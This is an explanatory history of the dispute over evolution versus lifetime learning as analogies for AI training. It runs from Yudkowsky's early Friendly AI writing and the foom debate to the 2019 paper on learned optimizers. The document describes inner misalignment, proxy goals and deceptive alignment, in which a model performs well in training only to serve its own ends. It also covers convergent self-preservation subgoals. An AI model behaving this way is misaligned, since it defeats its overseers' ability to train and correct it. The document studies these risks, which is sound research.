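# How the dispute over evolution and lifetime learning as analogies for AI training developed

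## Two ways to compare AI training with the making of human minds

People who write about the risks of advanced AI often reason from the human mind, the one known case of a generally intelligent mind produced by an automatic process. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but it produced creatures who care about music, justice and dessert. In the *evolution analogy*, natural selection stands for AI training and human minds for the trained AI. On this precedent, the AI may end up wanting something other than what its makers trained it for. Critics instead use the *lifetime-learning analogy*, in which one person's learning from birth stands for training and the adult for the trained AI. Some people doubt both analogies. The argument has run since at least 2001, much of it in essays on a few web forums. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the best-known users of the evolution analogy,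 and Steven Byrnes and Quintin Pope are among its most persistent critics.

Following the dispute takes a little biology and a little machine learning.

### Genes, fitness and learning

Organisms in a population differ from one another, and their offspring inherit some of the differences. Some of these inherited differences affect how many offspring an organism leaves. Through natural selection, which needs no planner, the variants that help organisms reproduce become common over many generations.

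Parents pass on the genome, the organism's DNA. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) treats as a count of evolution's "parameters". Each base pair is one of four letters, or two bits, so the genome holds roughly 750 megabytes. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) compares the genome, which he puts at under a gigabyte, with the more than 100 trillion synapses, or connections between nerve cells, in the human neocortex. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of human thought.) He later added a correction saying that a count of synapses does not measure stored information, since synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store none. He still concludes that people learn almost all of their knowledge after birth.

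*On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) describes the genome as closer to a control system than to a blueprint, encoding the processes by which cells build and adjust the organism as it develops. Selection can therefore favour a gene variant that changes how brains grow or learn, but it cannot directly change individual thoughts.

The quantity that selection is supposed to push upward is *inclusive genetic fitness* (IGF; biologists usually drop the "genetic"). Loosely, it is how well an organism passes on copies of its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives, compared with others in the population. The biologist W. D. Hamilton defined it more exactly in the 1960s. As *The inclusive fitness controversy* sets out his version, it is a weighted sum of the effects that an organism's behaviour has on reproductive success, with relatedness as the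 weight:

$$\text{IF}_i = \sum_j r_{ij}\, b_{ij}$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is the effect of organism $i$'s behaviour on the number of offspring that organism $j$ has, and $r_{ij}$ is how closely the two are related, which is 1 for the organism itself, 1/2 for a full sibling and 1/8 for a first cousin. This leads to Hamilton's rule, which says that selection can favour an act that leaves the actor with $c$ fewer offspring and a relative with $b$ more if $rb > c$. For selection to favour a sacrifice for a full sibling, the sibling has to gain more than two offspring for each one the actor loses.

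Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, report that most biologists interested in design have long agreed that selection leads organisms to act *as if* they were maximizing inclusive fitness. They also grant critics that other quantities, such as offspring number, accurately predict changes in gene frequency in a wider range of mathematical models. So "evolution optimized humans for IGF", a common sentence in the AI debate, is shorthand for a very useful approximation. The "as if" describes how organisms behave and leaves open what, if anything, they have in mind.

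A newborn's brain already has a good deal of structure, and experience changes it over a lifetime. Innate brain systems called *reward circuitry* help steer this change by turning events such as tasting sugar or feeling pain into signals that alter what a person learns to do. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, places this circuitry around the hypothalamus and brainstem, below the cortex, and argues that the cortex learns from scratch. He lists people who would probably disagree, including the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker. Others speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that evolution supplies each newborn with a cortex already able to do useful things. This disagreement matters for the choice of analogy because the more a newborn's brain can already do, the more of its "training" took place before birth.

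Learning of this kind does not enter the genome. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, goes through the cycle for an animal species. A generation is born, its members learn throughout their lives, and they die and the products of that learning disappear with them. Meanwhile differences in reproduction have slightly shifted the balance of traits in the next generation. (Humans are a partial exception, since they teach.)

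### Training and the trained model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters or "weights". At the start these are random and the network's output is useless. Training needs a measure of error, the loss $L$. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next in a text. Gradient descent works out, for every parameter at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves all of them a little in the direction that lowers it:

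$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the full list of parameters, $\nabla L$ is the gradient (the slopes just described) and $\eta$ is the step size. The usual version is called *stochastic* gradient descent, or SGD, because it estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step. In reinforcement learning the network acts, a reward function scores what happens, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely.

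The dispute depends on distinguishing a trained model from the learning algorithm that produces it. Byrnes illustrated the difference in 2021 with an AI that plays Pac-Man. The trained model takes in the pixels and outputs moves, while the learning algorithm edits the model so that it tends to play better. The reward function belongs to the training set-up. The finished model is a list of numbers that, run as a program, plays Pac-Man, and it will go on playing after someone deletes the training code. Gradient descent selected those numbers because they scored well during training. One can't tell from the update rule whether they also contain anything like a desire for a high score.

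### The two mappings

Both analogies fill in the same list of parts. They differ in which part of human history goes where.

| In AI training | In the evolution analogy | In the lifetime-learning analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Program code that people write | No clear counterpart | The genome |
| The training process | Natural selection over many generations | One person's learning from birth |
| What the process adjusts | The genome, and through it the brain | The connections in that person's brain |
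| **The objective** | Inclusive genetic fitness | Signals from the reward circuitry |
| **The result** (the trained model) | The human mind | The adult, with his or her knowledge, habits and wants |
| The researchers' search over designs | No clear counterpart | Evolution, at most |

Byrnes's 2021 essay describes both comparisons. He argues against the evolution analogy as a forecast of how people will build AGI. He prefers a mapping he calls "genome = code", because he expects engineers to keep designing learning algorithms by hand. In his example, the genome corresponds to the code repository for training and running a Pac-Man player.

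The bottom row has changed since 2021, when Byrnes left evolution out of his table because he thought the engineers who write the code had taken over its role. The version in Byrnes (2025), *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, gives evolution a modest place, as an automated search that researchers may run over a few settings, such as the step size $\eta$ or the arrangement of a network's layers.

Both columns describe real processes. Human beings came out of both, with lifetime learning nested inside evolution, and machine learning has a similar nesting. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes methods in which an outer loop chooses a network's starting parameters and an inner loop trains the network from that start by gradient descent. After the final test, the method discards everything the inner loop learned. The outer loop receives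 only a measure of how the final performance would have changed with a different starting point, which it uses to adjust the start. This resembles biology, where a lifetime's learning affects reproduction but doesn't enter the DNA. Gradient descent is the inner loop in these methods, corresponding to lifetime learning, whereas the evolution analogy treats it as the outer loop.

Some biologists with no stake in AI risk have made the first comparison. *The Genomic Code* (2024) treats genes and their regulatory interactions as a network with weights, and evolution as the process that trains it. It adds that the mechanisms differ, since evolution works by variation followed by selection while AI training typically uses the back-propagation of errors, and that the biological kind of learning is very indirect.

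A large language model may not fit either comparison well, a view that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, took in February 2026 in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He thought pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, lay somewhere between human learning and human evolution. Models start with random weights, while a brain starts with its regions already wired to inputs and outputs. Models also need trillions of words, far more than any person meets. He placed a trained model's ability to learn from the text it is given, without any change to its weights, between long-term and short-term human learning. He said he did not have the full answer.

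### One sweet tooth, described twice

On the evolution analogy, the story of a woman who likes sweet food starts long before her birth. Fruit and honey carried energy, so ancestors who sought them out left more descendants on average, and gene variants that made sugar pleasant spread. The objective is IGF, and the result is the woman herself, including her liking for sweetness. She wants the taste, not IGF. Her distant ancestors had no concept of a gene, and though she may have learned about genes at school, she doesn't choose food with them in mind. In her ancestors' surroundings, a liking for sweetness mostly led people to foods that also served IGF, but in a city full of confectionery it often doesn't, which is why ice cream became a stock example in this literature. Such a change between the situations that shaped a system and those it later meets is called a *distribution shift*.

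The lifetime-learning analogy divides the same liking into an innate part and a learned part. The innate part consists of a detector for sweetness on the tongue and a drive that produces a reward signal when the detector responds, with hunger adjusting the signal's strength. This part corresponds to code, since an engineer would write something like it into a reward function. The rest is learned. When a toddler eats a piece of mango, the reward signal fires and her brain strengthens whatever led up to it. Thousands of meals later, she is an adult who likes mango, knows which bakery is good and saves the last slice for her brother. In this analogy, the reward signal is the objective, and the adult's tastes and plans are the result.

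The innate pull toward sugar is therefore part of the result in the evolution analogy and part of the specification in the lifetime learning analogy. Two writers can agree on every fact about sugar and still draw different lessons. One may conclude that evolution failed to pass on its objective, and the other that a person's adult wants have a lot to do with what she found rewarding as a child.

The second telling also has a gap, between maximizing reward and what the person wants. Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, imagines a button that would stimulate a person's reward circuitry to the maximum but would also kill a beloved family member. Most people would not press it. Our woman would rather keep her brother, which is a failure by the standard of maximizing reward. Choosing one comparison over the other does not by itself settle how worried to be about AI. Pope says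 outright that he is not claiming humans are aligned with their reward, or that the human case shows the problem to be easy for AI, and Byrnes wrote in 2021 that he had no idea which of his two development scenarios would make safe AGI easier to build.

### Wants and abilities

The sweet tooth is evidence about whether the product of an optimizing process wants what the process selected for, which may be called the **value question**. AI-safety writers use the term *inner misalignment* when a trained system pursues a different objective from the one it was trained on. The relevant rows of the table are the objective and the result.

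People also use human evolution to argue about the **capability question**, which is whether abilities grow steadily or jump. Our ancestors spent a very long time as apes with little effect on the world. Then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, their descendants built cities and went to the Moon, though selection had never bred them for skills like rocket engineering. Pope's 2023 essay summarizes and rejects the corresponding argument about AI. In that argument, gradient descent would create some "inner thing" that is not gradient descent and that gains abilities much faster than gradient descent could add them, so AI would shoot ahead within a small part of its training.

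The argument for a sudden jump depends on a difference in speed between a slow outer process and a fast inner one, and the objective hardly matters. The evolution analogy includes this difference, since a brain can learn in an afternoon what natural selection could not have supplied in a thousand generations. In the lifetime-learning analogy, training is already the fast process, so anyone who expects a sudden jump has to explain it another way.

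The two questions are separate. An AI might develop goals its makers didn't intend while its abilities grow gradually, or its abilities might jump suddenly while its goals stay as intended. Pope's 2022 essay dealt with values and put off the question of sudden capability gains, which he took up in 2023. Soares combined the two questions in 2022 under the name *sharp left turn*, a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly generalize widely while its alignment does not.

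This distinction matters for the rest of the history because a good reply to one argument can leave the other unanswered. If someone showed that human civilization took off because people began to teach one another and keep records, and that nothing sudden happened inside the brain, that would count against expecting a similar leap from AI. It would not change the observation that natural selection "trained" for offspring and produced people who use contraception.

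## Evolution in Yudkowsky's early writing on Friendly AI, 2001 to 2008

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the earliest text relevant to this dispute, Yudkowsky (2001) treats evolution mostly as a reason to think that an AI need not turn out like a person. The nearly book-length text describes how programmers might build a "Friendly" AI, one that can make plans in the real world and whose actions help people rather than harm them. Yudkowsky published it through the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

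Yudkowsky had in mind a "seed AI", a program that people write and that then improves its own code. It has one top goal, Friendliness, and pursues other goals only because it predicts that they will serve that one. The programmers explain their reasons to it and answer its questions about hard cases. This design differs greatly from gradient descent, in which nobody writes down the goals.

### Motives that selection put there

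Yudkowsky wrote that people have an innate, evolved tendency to abuse power, and that much of human ethics therefore warns against acquiring too much of it. A mind that never evolved this tendency might not need the warning. He even sketched a "Sysop Scenario", in which a Friendly superintelligence acts as an operating system for all the matter in human space and makes it physically impossible to hurt anyone without their consent. Such an arrangement would likely lead to tyranny if a human were in charge, but he thought this objection might not apply to a mind with a different history.

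Yudkowsky's longest example is a punch in the nose. A person who is punched feels adrenaline and makes a fist before thinking about it. A young AI might only conclude that it should not stand there next time. To decide to hit back, it would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that the attacker was hostile to it in particular, and that people attack less when they expect retaliation. Humans skip this reasoning because selection built the response into them. Yudkowsky called such a response a "complex functional adaptation", a mechanism with many interacting parts that took a long history of selection to assemble. He thought one would not appear in source code by itself.

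Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to selfishness. Selection works mainly on individuals, so human instincts all revolve around an "I". In his view, a mind needs an extra part to be selfish, and an AI without that part is not suppressing any selfishness. He called this difference the foundation stone of Friendly AI. He answered the common question of whether AIs would decide to serve their own goals instead of humanity's by asking where such goals would come from.

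Under the later evolution analogy, the answer to that question is that such motives would come from training. In 2001 Yudkowsky was using evolution to dismiss fears about resentful or power-hungry machines, but he didn't think this made AI safe. He also described "convergent subgoals", such as staying in existence and becoming more effective, which are useful for a great many different top goals. An AI with a badly chosen goal could convert the solar system into computing hardware without any evolved lust for power. This danger follows from the goal and some planning, so the argument for it doesn't depend on human evolution.

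### The machine that seemed to want 67

One passage from 2001 comes much closer to the later analogy. It quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who held that organisms are "best viewed as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers". To illustrate this, Yudkowsky imagines a mathematical universe in which an adding machine gains some reproductive advantage by turning the numbers it meets into 67. It adds 5 to 62, 4 to 63 and 3 to 64, so anyone watching would say that it wants 67 and knows how to subtract.

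The machine then encounters 61 and adds 8, making 69, which would be very surprising if it were aiming at 67. It makes sense if the machine is a collection of reflexes, each with its own history, and selection has not yet produced a good one for 61. Yudkowsky next supposes that the environment changes and 68 becomes the best number. A machine with a general ability to subtract would need only one mutation to adjust, but this one has to change reflex by reflex over many generations, because genes cannot plan ahead.

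This example already contains nearly all of the value question. Selection favoured 67, but 67 is nowhere inside the machine, and this becomes visible only in an unfamiliar case. Yudkowsky was explaining how to think about living things, however. He intended the AI he wanted to build to contain its goal in a form that both the AI and its programmers could inspect.

### What happens if someone breeds an AI

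Some researchers at the time wanted to create AI through evolution. They hoped to make many copies of a program, vary them, keep the best performers and repeat the process. Yudkowsky remarks early on that letting a diverse population of AIs interact and evolve would make Friendliness "substantially more difficult", and he discusses evolution again in a section called "Directed Evolution in Goal Systems".

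He begins with efficiency. Natural selection, on his account, is what remains of design-and-test when the designer has no intelligence at all. Suppose a mind has 1,000 units of computing power to spend on improving itself, and testing a proposed change costs 10. If it makes $n$ attempts, the thought available for each one is

$$\frac{1000}{n} - 10$$

With a fixed amount of computing power, an AI can make one attempt with 990 units of thought behind it, ten attempts with 90 each, fifty with 10 each, or a hundred blind ones. Natural evolution can make only blind attempts. Yudkowsky expected that an AI with any real intelligence would do better by thinking, and that blind mutation would stay useful only for small components such as a sorting routine.

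In the safety argument's example, someone copies a basic AI, mutates the copies at random and breeds from those that play chess best. The process has no foresight, so it can't detect in advance that a mutation will break something valuable, and the score measures only chess. A mutation that damages another ability but frees up a little capacity for chess therefore counts as an improvement.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI evolved to play chess need not have an urge to survive and reproduce, though many people assumed that anything evolved must. He pointed out that opponents threaten the AI's pawns, while only a lost game threatens its code, so it would evolve an instinct for protecting pawns and none for protecting its own memory. Even if the programmers initially gave it a wish to reproduce, and it played chess for that reason, the wish would add nothing to its play. Over time, any set of top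 goals would collapse into the simplest one that did the job, which is winning at chess.

Yudkowsky had a more general worry about context-sensitivity, his term for pursuing a subgoal only as far as it serves the purpose behind it. Elsewhere in the same work he describes an AI that controls city traffic and treats smooth traffic as good in itself. Having never learned that traffic matters because people matter, it might start running over pedestrians to increase speeds. Selection could preserve that context only if the tests included situations where it made a difference. Yudkowsky doubted that any self-contained test could cover as wide a range of contexts as the real world, so he expected blind evolution to erase context-sensitivity eventually.

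This is the closest his 2001 writing on evolution comes to a claim about training, and much of it still holds if a loss function replaces the chess score. Nothing in the process protects what the measure ignores. The part about blind damage applies less well, because gradient descent doesn't mutate at random.

The predicted failure also differs from the one that the evolution analogy was later used to illustrate. In the chess story, the AI ends up wanting to win, which is what the tournament rewarded, and the disaster is that it cares about nothing else. The later argument, which the 2019 work on mesa-optimizers made more formal, is about inner misalignment, in which a trained system pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. The AI's instinct to protect pawns hints at this problem, since saving pawns is only a means to winning, but Yudkowsky did not develop the idea.

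Yudkowsky also considered how safe evolution could be made. If the process started from a mature Friendly AI, that AI could screen each mutation before testing it. He proposed two layers of screening, the first using a tenth of the available capacity and strict enough to catch everything on its own. If anything slipped past the first layer, the project should stop, even if the second layer caught it. He thought that a community of Friendly AIs with access to their own source code could keep selection from corrupting them. He noted that genuine altruists occasionally appear even among humans, who had no such protection.

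Yudkowsky judged undirected evolution unsafe and could see no way to fix it. He thought directed evolution might work but would still be substantially less safe than having an AI modify itself. The Singularity Institute had no plans to use either. He worried that others might, because the method was popular among academics and evolutionary projects could end up with ten times the funding and hardware. He wrote that evolution turns brute computing power into intelligence, and that with enough computing power the builders may not need a finished theory. He meant evolutionary algorithms, but the description also fits the deep learning of the following decades rather well.

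Neural networks worried him less. In a table of optimistic and cautious assumptions, he listed "self-opaque neural nets" as optimistic, along with training that persists. An AI like that would lack the skill to rewrite its goals or resist correction, so its programmers could still change it. The cautious assumption was that the AI would understand its own goal system completely.

### The taste bud and the cookie

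Yudkowsky returned to Tooby and Cosmides in a blog post of 11 November 2007, this time using food as the example. He wrote that food has changed over the past fifty thousand years while human taste buds have stayed the same. Bread lacks nutrients that leaves and nuts reliably supplied, but people can't taste that they are missing. A scoop of ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could have found. Yudkowsky called it a superstimulus, something that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the things the response evolved for.

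Yudkowsky argued that someone deliberately trying to maximize their inclusive genetic fitness would never eat a cookie unless they were starving, because in modern conditions overeating leads to getting fat, which leads to fewer dates and fewer children. People eat cookies anyway, so he concluded that they can't be aiming at fitness and are instead executing an adaptation.

This is the earliest form of the ice cream example, which later writers used in arguments about AI. The post is about the habit of reading a maker's purpose into the thing made, and it doesn't mention AI. A designer meant a screwdriver to turn screws, but that intention exists in the designer's head, and the screwdriver won't change shape to fit a different screw. Taste buds had no designer and were inherited from a long line of ancestors.

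Yudkowsky also distinguished what caused the taste bud from what it physically is, a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry. This founding example of the evolution analogy, from 2007, therefore already included the learning step that the lifetime-learning analogy relies on, though only as a detail.

One reader objected in the comments that the contrast between executing adaptations and maximizing fitness is false. The chess computer Deep Blue maximizes its expected position by executing instructions, the reader argued, and organisms likewise maximize their expected fitness by executing adaptations, but their expectations are wrong in unfamiliar environments. Other readers answered that Deep Blue calculates how good its position is, whereas most animals represent food and mates but not fitness. They added that a theory that counts even a deliberately childless person as a fitness-maximizer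 can explain any behaviour.

The objection is fair in biology, where researchers rely heavily on treating organisms as if they maximize fitness. It is weaker as a claim about what organisms want. A maximizer with mistaken expectations should change course when someone corrects them, but people who learn that dessert is bad for their reproductive prospects still like dessert.

Later that month Yudkowsky drew a different conclusion from the same facts. Natural selection had a single criterion, yet it produced humans with many separate desires, for children and status but also for music, play and learning. He called the result "godshatter", a word from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which had been on his 2001 reading list. He argued that nobody should expect human values to reduce to one simple principle. This implies that anyone planning to write an AI's goals by hand would have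 a great deal to write. The argument leaves open whether a trained system would absorb the goals its trainers intended.

Yudkowsky did discuss training in these years, in a 2008 book chapter on AI as a global risk, but he illustrated it with a story about tanks rather than with evolution. In the story, which he warned might be apocryphal, an army project trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. The lesson is that a system can do perfectly on its training examples and still have learned the wrong thing. People later used the cookie example to make the same point.

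In the same chapter, Yudkowsky also used evolution to warn again against picturing AI as human. On the question of capability, he stressed that selection had acted on hominid brains more or less steadily, while the practical results came quickly.

### How fast the apes became human

The argument about speed was discussed most fully in late 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They disagreed about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it far surpassed the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts.

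On 23 November Yudkowsky posted a dialogue between two observers who have watched the whole history of the universe but have never seen intelligence. The Believer thinks that the new "hominids", with their brains and language, will design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic finds this absurd, because he knows that natural selection takes millions of years to do so. He says that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years, and that the best thing hominids have made is a hand axe. He also asks why chimpanzees, which share 95 per cent of the hominids' genome, wouldn't do 95 per cent as well.

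The Believer boldly predicts that in a billion years brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in just a decade, and the joke is that this is too cautious. Yudkowsky was arguing that past rates of progress are a poor guide when a new kind of optimizer arrives. But the Believer can only guess about the chimpanzees. Slightly better abstraction might allow much faster learning, or there might be a threshold that a mind either crosses or doesn't.

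The next day Yudkowsky proposed a mechanism he called a cascade. Modelling other members of the group may have led to better modelling of oneself, which supported language, which made politics possible, which rewarded whoever could outwit the rest. He didn't insist on this order, since the fossil record can't settle it. His main point was that selection need not have sped up at any point, which he described as "walking at a constant rate, we fell up the stairs". It kept going at its usual pace and happened to reach a place where each improvement opened the way to another.

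To show how a smooth process can have an abrupt result, he described the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Everything depends on a number $k$, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If one generation has $N_0$ fissions, then $n$ generations later there are

$$N_n = N_0 k^n$$

At $k = 0.9994$ the reaction halves about every 1,155 generations and dies away, while at $k = 1.0006$, the value Fermi's team reached, it doubles over the same interval and keeps doubling. Moving a control rod is enough to shift the reaction from one to the other. An AI whose improvements each led to slightly more than one further improvement would resemble the second case. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact, because a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He also acknowledged that the evidence from human origins was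 a sample of one, produced by an optimization process very different from human thought.

Hanson had already offered his own comparison, to Douglas Engelbart, who saw in the 1960s that computers could help build better computer tools. Engelbart's team invented the mouse and demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. If tools that improve tools could let a small group get far ahead of everyone else, his team seemed a good candidate, but it lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky replied that a computer mouse is a poor analogy for a better brain.

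Hanson accepted that early humans had stumbled on some key innovation in the brain. He argued that they pulled ahead of other apes because useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another. Chimpanzees had no way to acquire the innovation, so it could spread only as humans themselves spread. Among humans, new ideas leak out through imitation and talk, which limits how far ahead an inventor can get. Hanson therefore asked what would stop AI innovations from leaking in the same way.

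Yudkowsky replied that improvements wouldn't leak to humans even if AIs traded them among themselves, because a person can't install a better cortical algorithm or faster neurons. That is a good answer to the suggestion that humans would share in the gains, but it gives less support to the claim that a single AI would outpace all the others. Hanson pointed this out and asked again why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the rest. The printed exchange under that post ends with his question.

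Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed more about who would keep the benefits of a jump than about whether jumps happen. Hanson's remark about imitation resembles the argument Pope made at length in 2023 that culture explains the human takeoff. But Hanson used it to argue that power would stay spread out, and he did not claim that human brains had changed only gradually.

Neither side of this debate maps evolution onto training. In Yudkowsky's version, natural selection is the old optimizer and the human brain is the new one. In the future, human engineers are the old optimizer and an AI that rewrites itself is the new one, and the speed comes from the rewriting. To apply the argument to a network trained by gradient descent, someone would have to substitute the training run for natural selection and expect the leap to happen during the run. Yudkowsky's account of the cascade made that substitution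 easy, because in it hominids advanced rapidly while the process shaping them continued exactly as before.

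## The 2019 paper on learned optimizers and the first objections

*Optimization daemons*, an article on the technical explainer site Arbital, came closer than the 2008 debate to treating natural selection as a model for what AI training might produce. The LessWrong Wiki page of the same name dates the article to "probably" 2016 and adds that Wei Dai had raised a similar idea earlier on a mailing list.

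The Arbital article argues that enough optimization pressure can turn the thing being optimized into an optimizer. Natural selection worked on DNA until, in one case, the DNA specified brains that could plan. At first these brains' goals were aligned with reproduction, which is why selection kept them. Then the brains began to share ideas, their abilities grew very quickly, their circumstances changed, and their goals no longer reliably led to more copies of the DNA. The article calls humans "daemons" of natural selection. Its account connects the question of values to the question of capabilities, because the sudden growth in ability causes the goals to diverge from fitness.

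The article describes a danger in an AGI that already exists and is optimizing some part of itself. In its example, a daemon takes over the AGI and tries to maximize something that used to correlate with the amount of available computer memory. Optimization in the systems of the time seemed too weak to produce a daemon. The article also warns that although people turned out kinder than natural selection, this gives no reason to expect the same of an AI's daemons.

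In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues moved the discussion of the danger to ordinary machine learning, where the outer process is a training run that people set up. They also wanted to replace the word "daemon", which came from discussions about humans and evolution, because they thought it made people picture something too human. They proposed *mesa-optimizer*, with "mesa" (below) as the opposite of "meta" (above).

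### The vocabulary

Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word *optimizer* for a system that internally searches through possibilities, such as plans or actions, for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, so behaviour alone can't settle whether the system is an optimizer. A chess program that searches through possible moves qualifies, but a network that labels photographs generally doesn't, even though training optimized it heavily. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because the search for a design that keeps water in a bottle was done by the person who designed it.

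The training algorithm, usually gradient descent, is the *base optimizer*, and the criterion it uses to choose between models is the *base objective*. The model it finds may also run a search. Such a model is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion it uses to choose between its options is the *mesa-objective*. Programmers write the base objective or train a model to supply it, but they don't write the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective the base optimizer found that produced good performance in training. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole trained network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

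The simplest example in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is an agent trained to navigate mazes and rewarded for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. Later the agent enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. It may head for a door, or it may skilfully navigate to the nearest red object.

| Term | In the maze | In human evolution |
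|---|---|---|
| Base optimizer | The training algorithm | Natural selection |
| Base objective | Reach a door | Inclusive genetic fitness |
| Mesa-optimizer | A network that plans routes | The human brain |
| Mesa-objective | Perhaps "reach something red" | Food, company, freedom from pain and so on |

An agent that goes for red things is *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. If the two also agree in new situations, the agent is *robustly aligned*. Closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective is the *inner alignment problem*. The *outer alignment problem*, which is older, is to write a base objective that captures what the programmers want.

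### When training should produce a mismatch

For inner misalignment of this kind, training must first produce a mesa-optimizer, and that mesa-optimizer must then have the wrong objective.

Varied tasks are the main reason to expect a mesa-optimizer at all. Suppose a task comes in $N$ variants, each of which needs its own way of behaving. The base optimizer has $P$ bits of optimization power, where one bit cuts the remaining candidates in half. It can spend $f(x)$ of these on building a model able to do $x$ bits of search for itself whenever it runs, but it has to divide the rest among the variants. The total for each variant is

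$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and the model assumes that training picks the $x$ that makes this largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(x) = N$. If each extra bit of search costs more to build than the last, more variety therefore means more search inside the model. Take $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, purely as an illustration. With 2 variants the best $x$ is 1, and training supplies nearly all of the 500.5 bits that each variant gets. With 40 variants the best $x$ is 20, and the model's own search supplies 20 of the 35.

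The paper presents this as a toy model with many questionable simplifications. It also gives reasons why training might or might not produce a search algorithm. A short program that can solve any maze may be simpler than a list of every turn in one long maze, so a preference for simple models favours search. A penalty on running time disfavours search. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm if a partial one is useless.

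If a mesa-optimizer does appear, its objective can go wrong because of what training measures:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ is its policy, the behaviour that results from optimizing its own objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$. The base optimizer scores only the behaviour, not $O_{\text{mesa}}$. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. Nothing else can light the lamp, and the reward depends only on the light. A model whose objective is light and a model whose objective is button presses will both press as often as they can. The reward arrives with the light, so the data show which objective is rewarded, but both models get the same score.

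"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives several reasons why training might produce a model with the wrong objective. Many objectives besides the intended one fit the training data. Pursuing a proxy for the intended objective can also take much less thinking. A child who dislikes pain simply tries not to stub a toe, but a child who cared only about spreading genes would first have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later. Proxies are also often simpler to represent, because they refer to things the model observes directly.

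The order in which a model learns might also favour proxies, because it must learn how its actions affect a proxy before it can use knowledge of how the proxy affects the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that a model may first become competent at pursuing proxies and then "possibly" become better aligned. They devote a section to a worse possibility, *deceptive alignment*, in which a model comes to understand the base objective and scores well on it during training only as a means to its own ends.

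"Risks from Learned Optimization" said that current systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers and that nobody knew whether future ones would.

### How much the paper rests on evolution

"Risks from Learned Optimization" first mentions evolution as an example "in a different domain", after defining its terms. Selection is the base optimizer, human brains are mesa-optimizers, and a decision not to have children may show that their objectives differ. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)", adding that they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny and that more careful arguments come later.

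An existence proof here means one case in which an outer search produced an inner search with a different objective. Such a case shows that this is possible, but not how often gradient descent would do the same.

The later arguments again use evolution as an illustration. Plants, with fixed responses tuned by selection, stand for a base optimizer that spreads its effort thinly over many situations, and humans stand for a learner that does its own searching. The stubbed toe example illustrates how proxies save computation. The toy model and the lamp don't depend on biology, so someone who rejected both biological examples would still have to answer the arguments based on them.

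"Risks from Learned Optimization" also notes a difference between evolution and training. Selection acts on DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly and in far less detail, whereas gradient descent sets each parameter directly. The paper calls the evolutionary case an "information funnel". The funnel favours compact designs, and therefore mesa-optimizers, but it also makes robust alignment harder to encode. Early humans could not have inferred the existence of DNA from what they saw or heard, so a person aligned with evolution would have needed an inborn model of genetics, which takes much more information to specify than a liking for food. By the paper's reasoning, human evolution was unusually likely to end in a mismatch, and a network is less likely to do so if its training data contain information about its objective.

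### Christiano on the jump from apes to humans

The 2019 paper has little on the sudden growth in ability that had been part of the daemon story. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later gave feedback on drafts of the paper, had already disputed that part in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued for what he called a slow takeoff, though it was slow only compared with Yudkowsky's scenario. He defined it as world economic output completing a doubling over four years before the first doubling within a single year.

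*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* notes that the usual evidence for a jump in AI capability is the rapid rise of humans from ape-like ancestors. If AI follows the same path, a system slightly worse than a world-changing one might be nearly useless, as a chimpanzee is for engineering, and people would have little warning.

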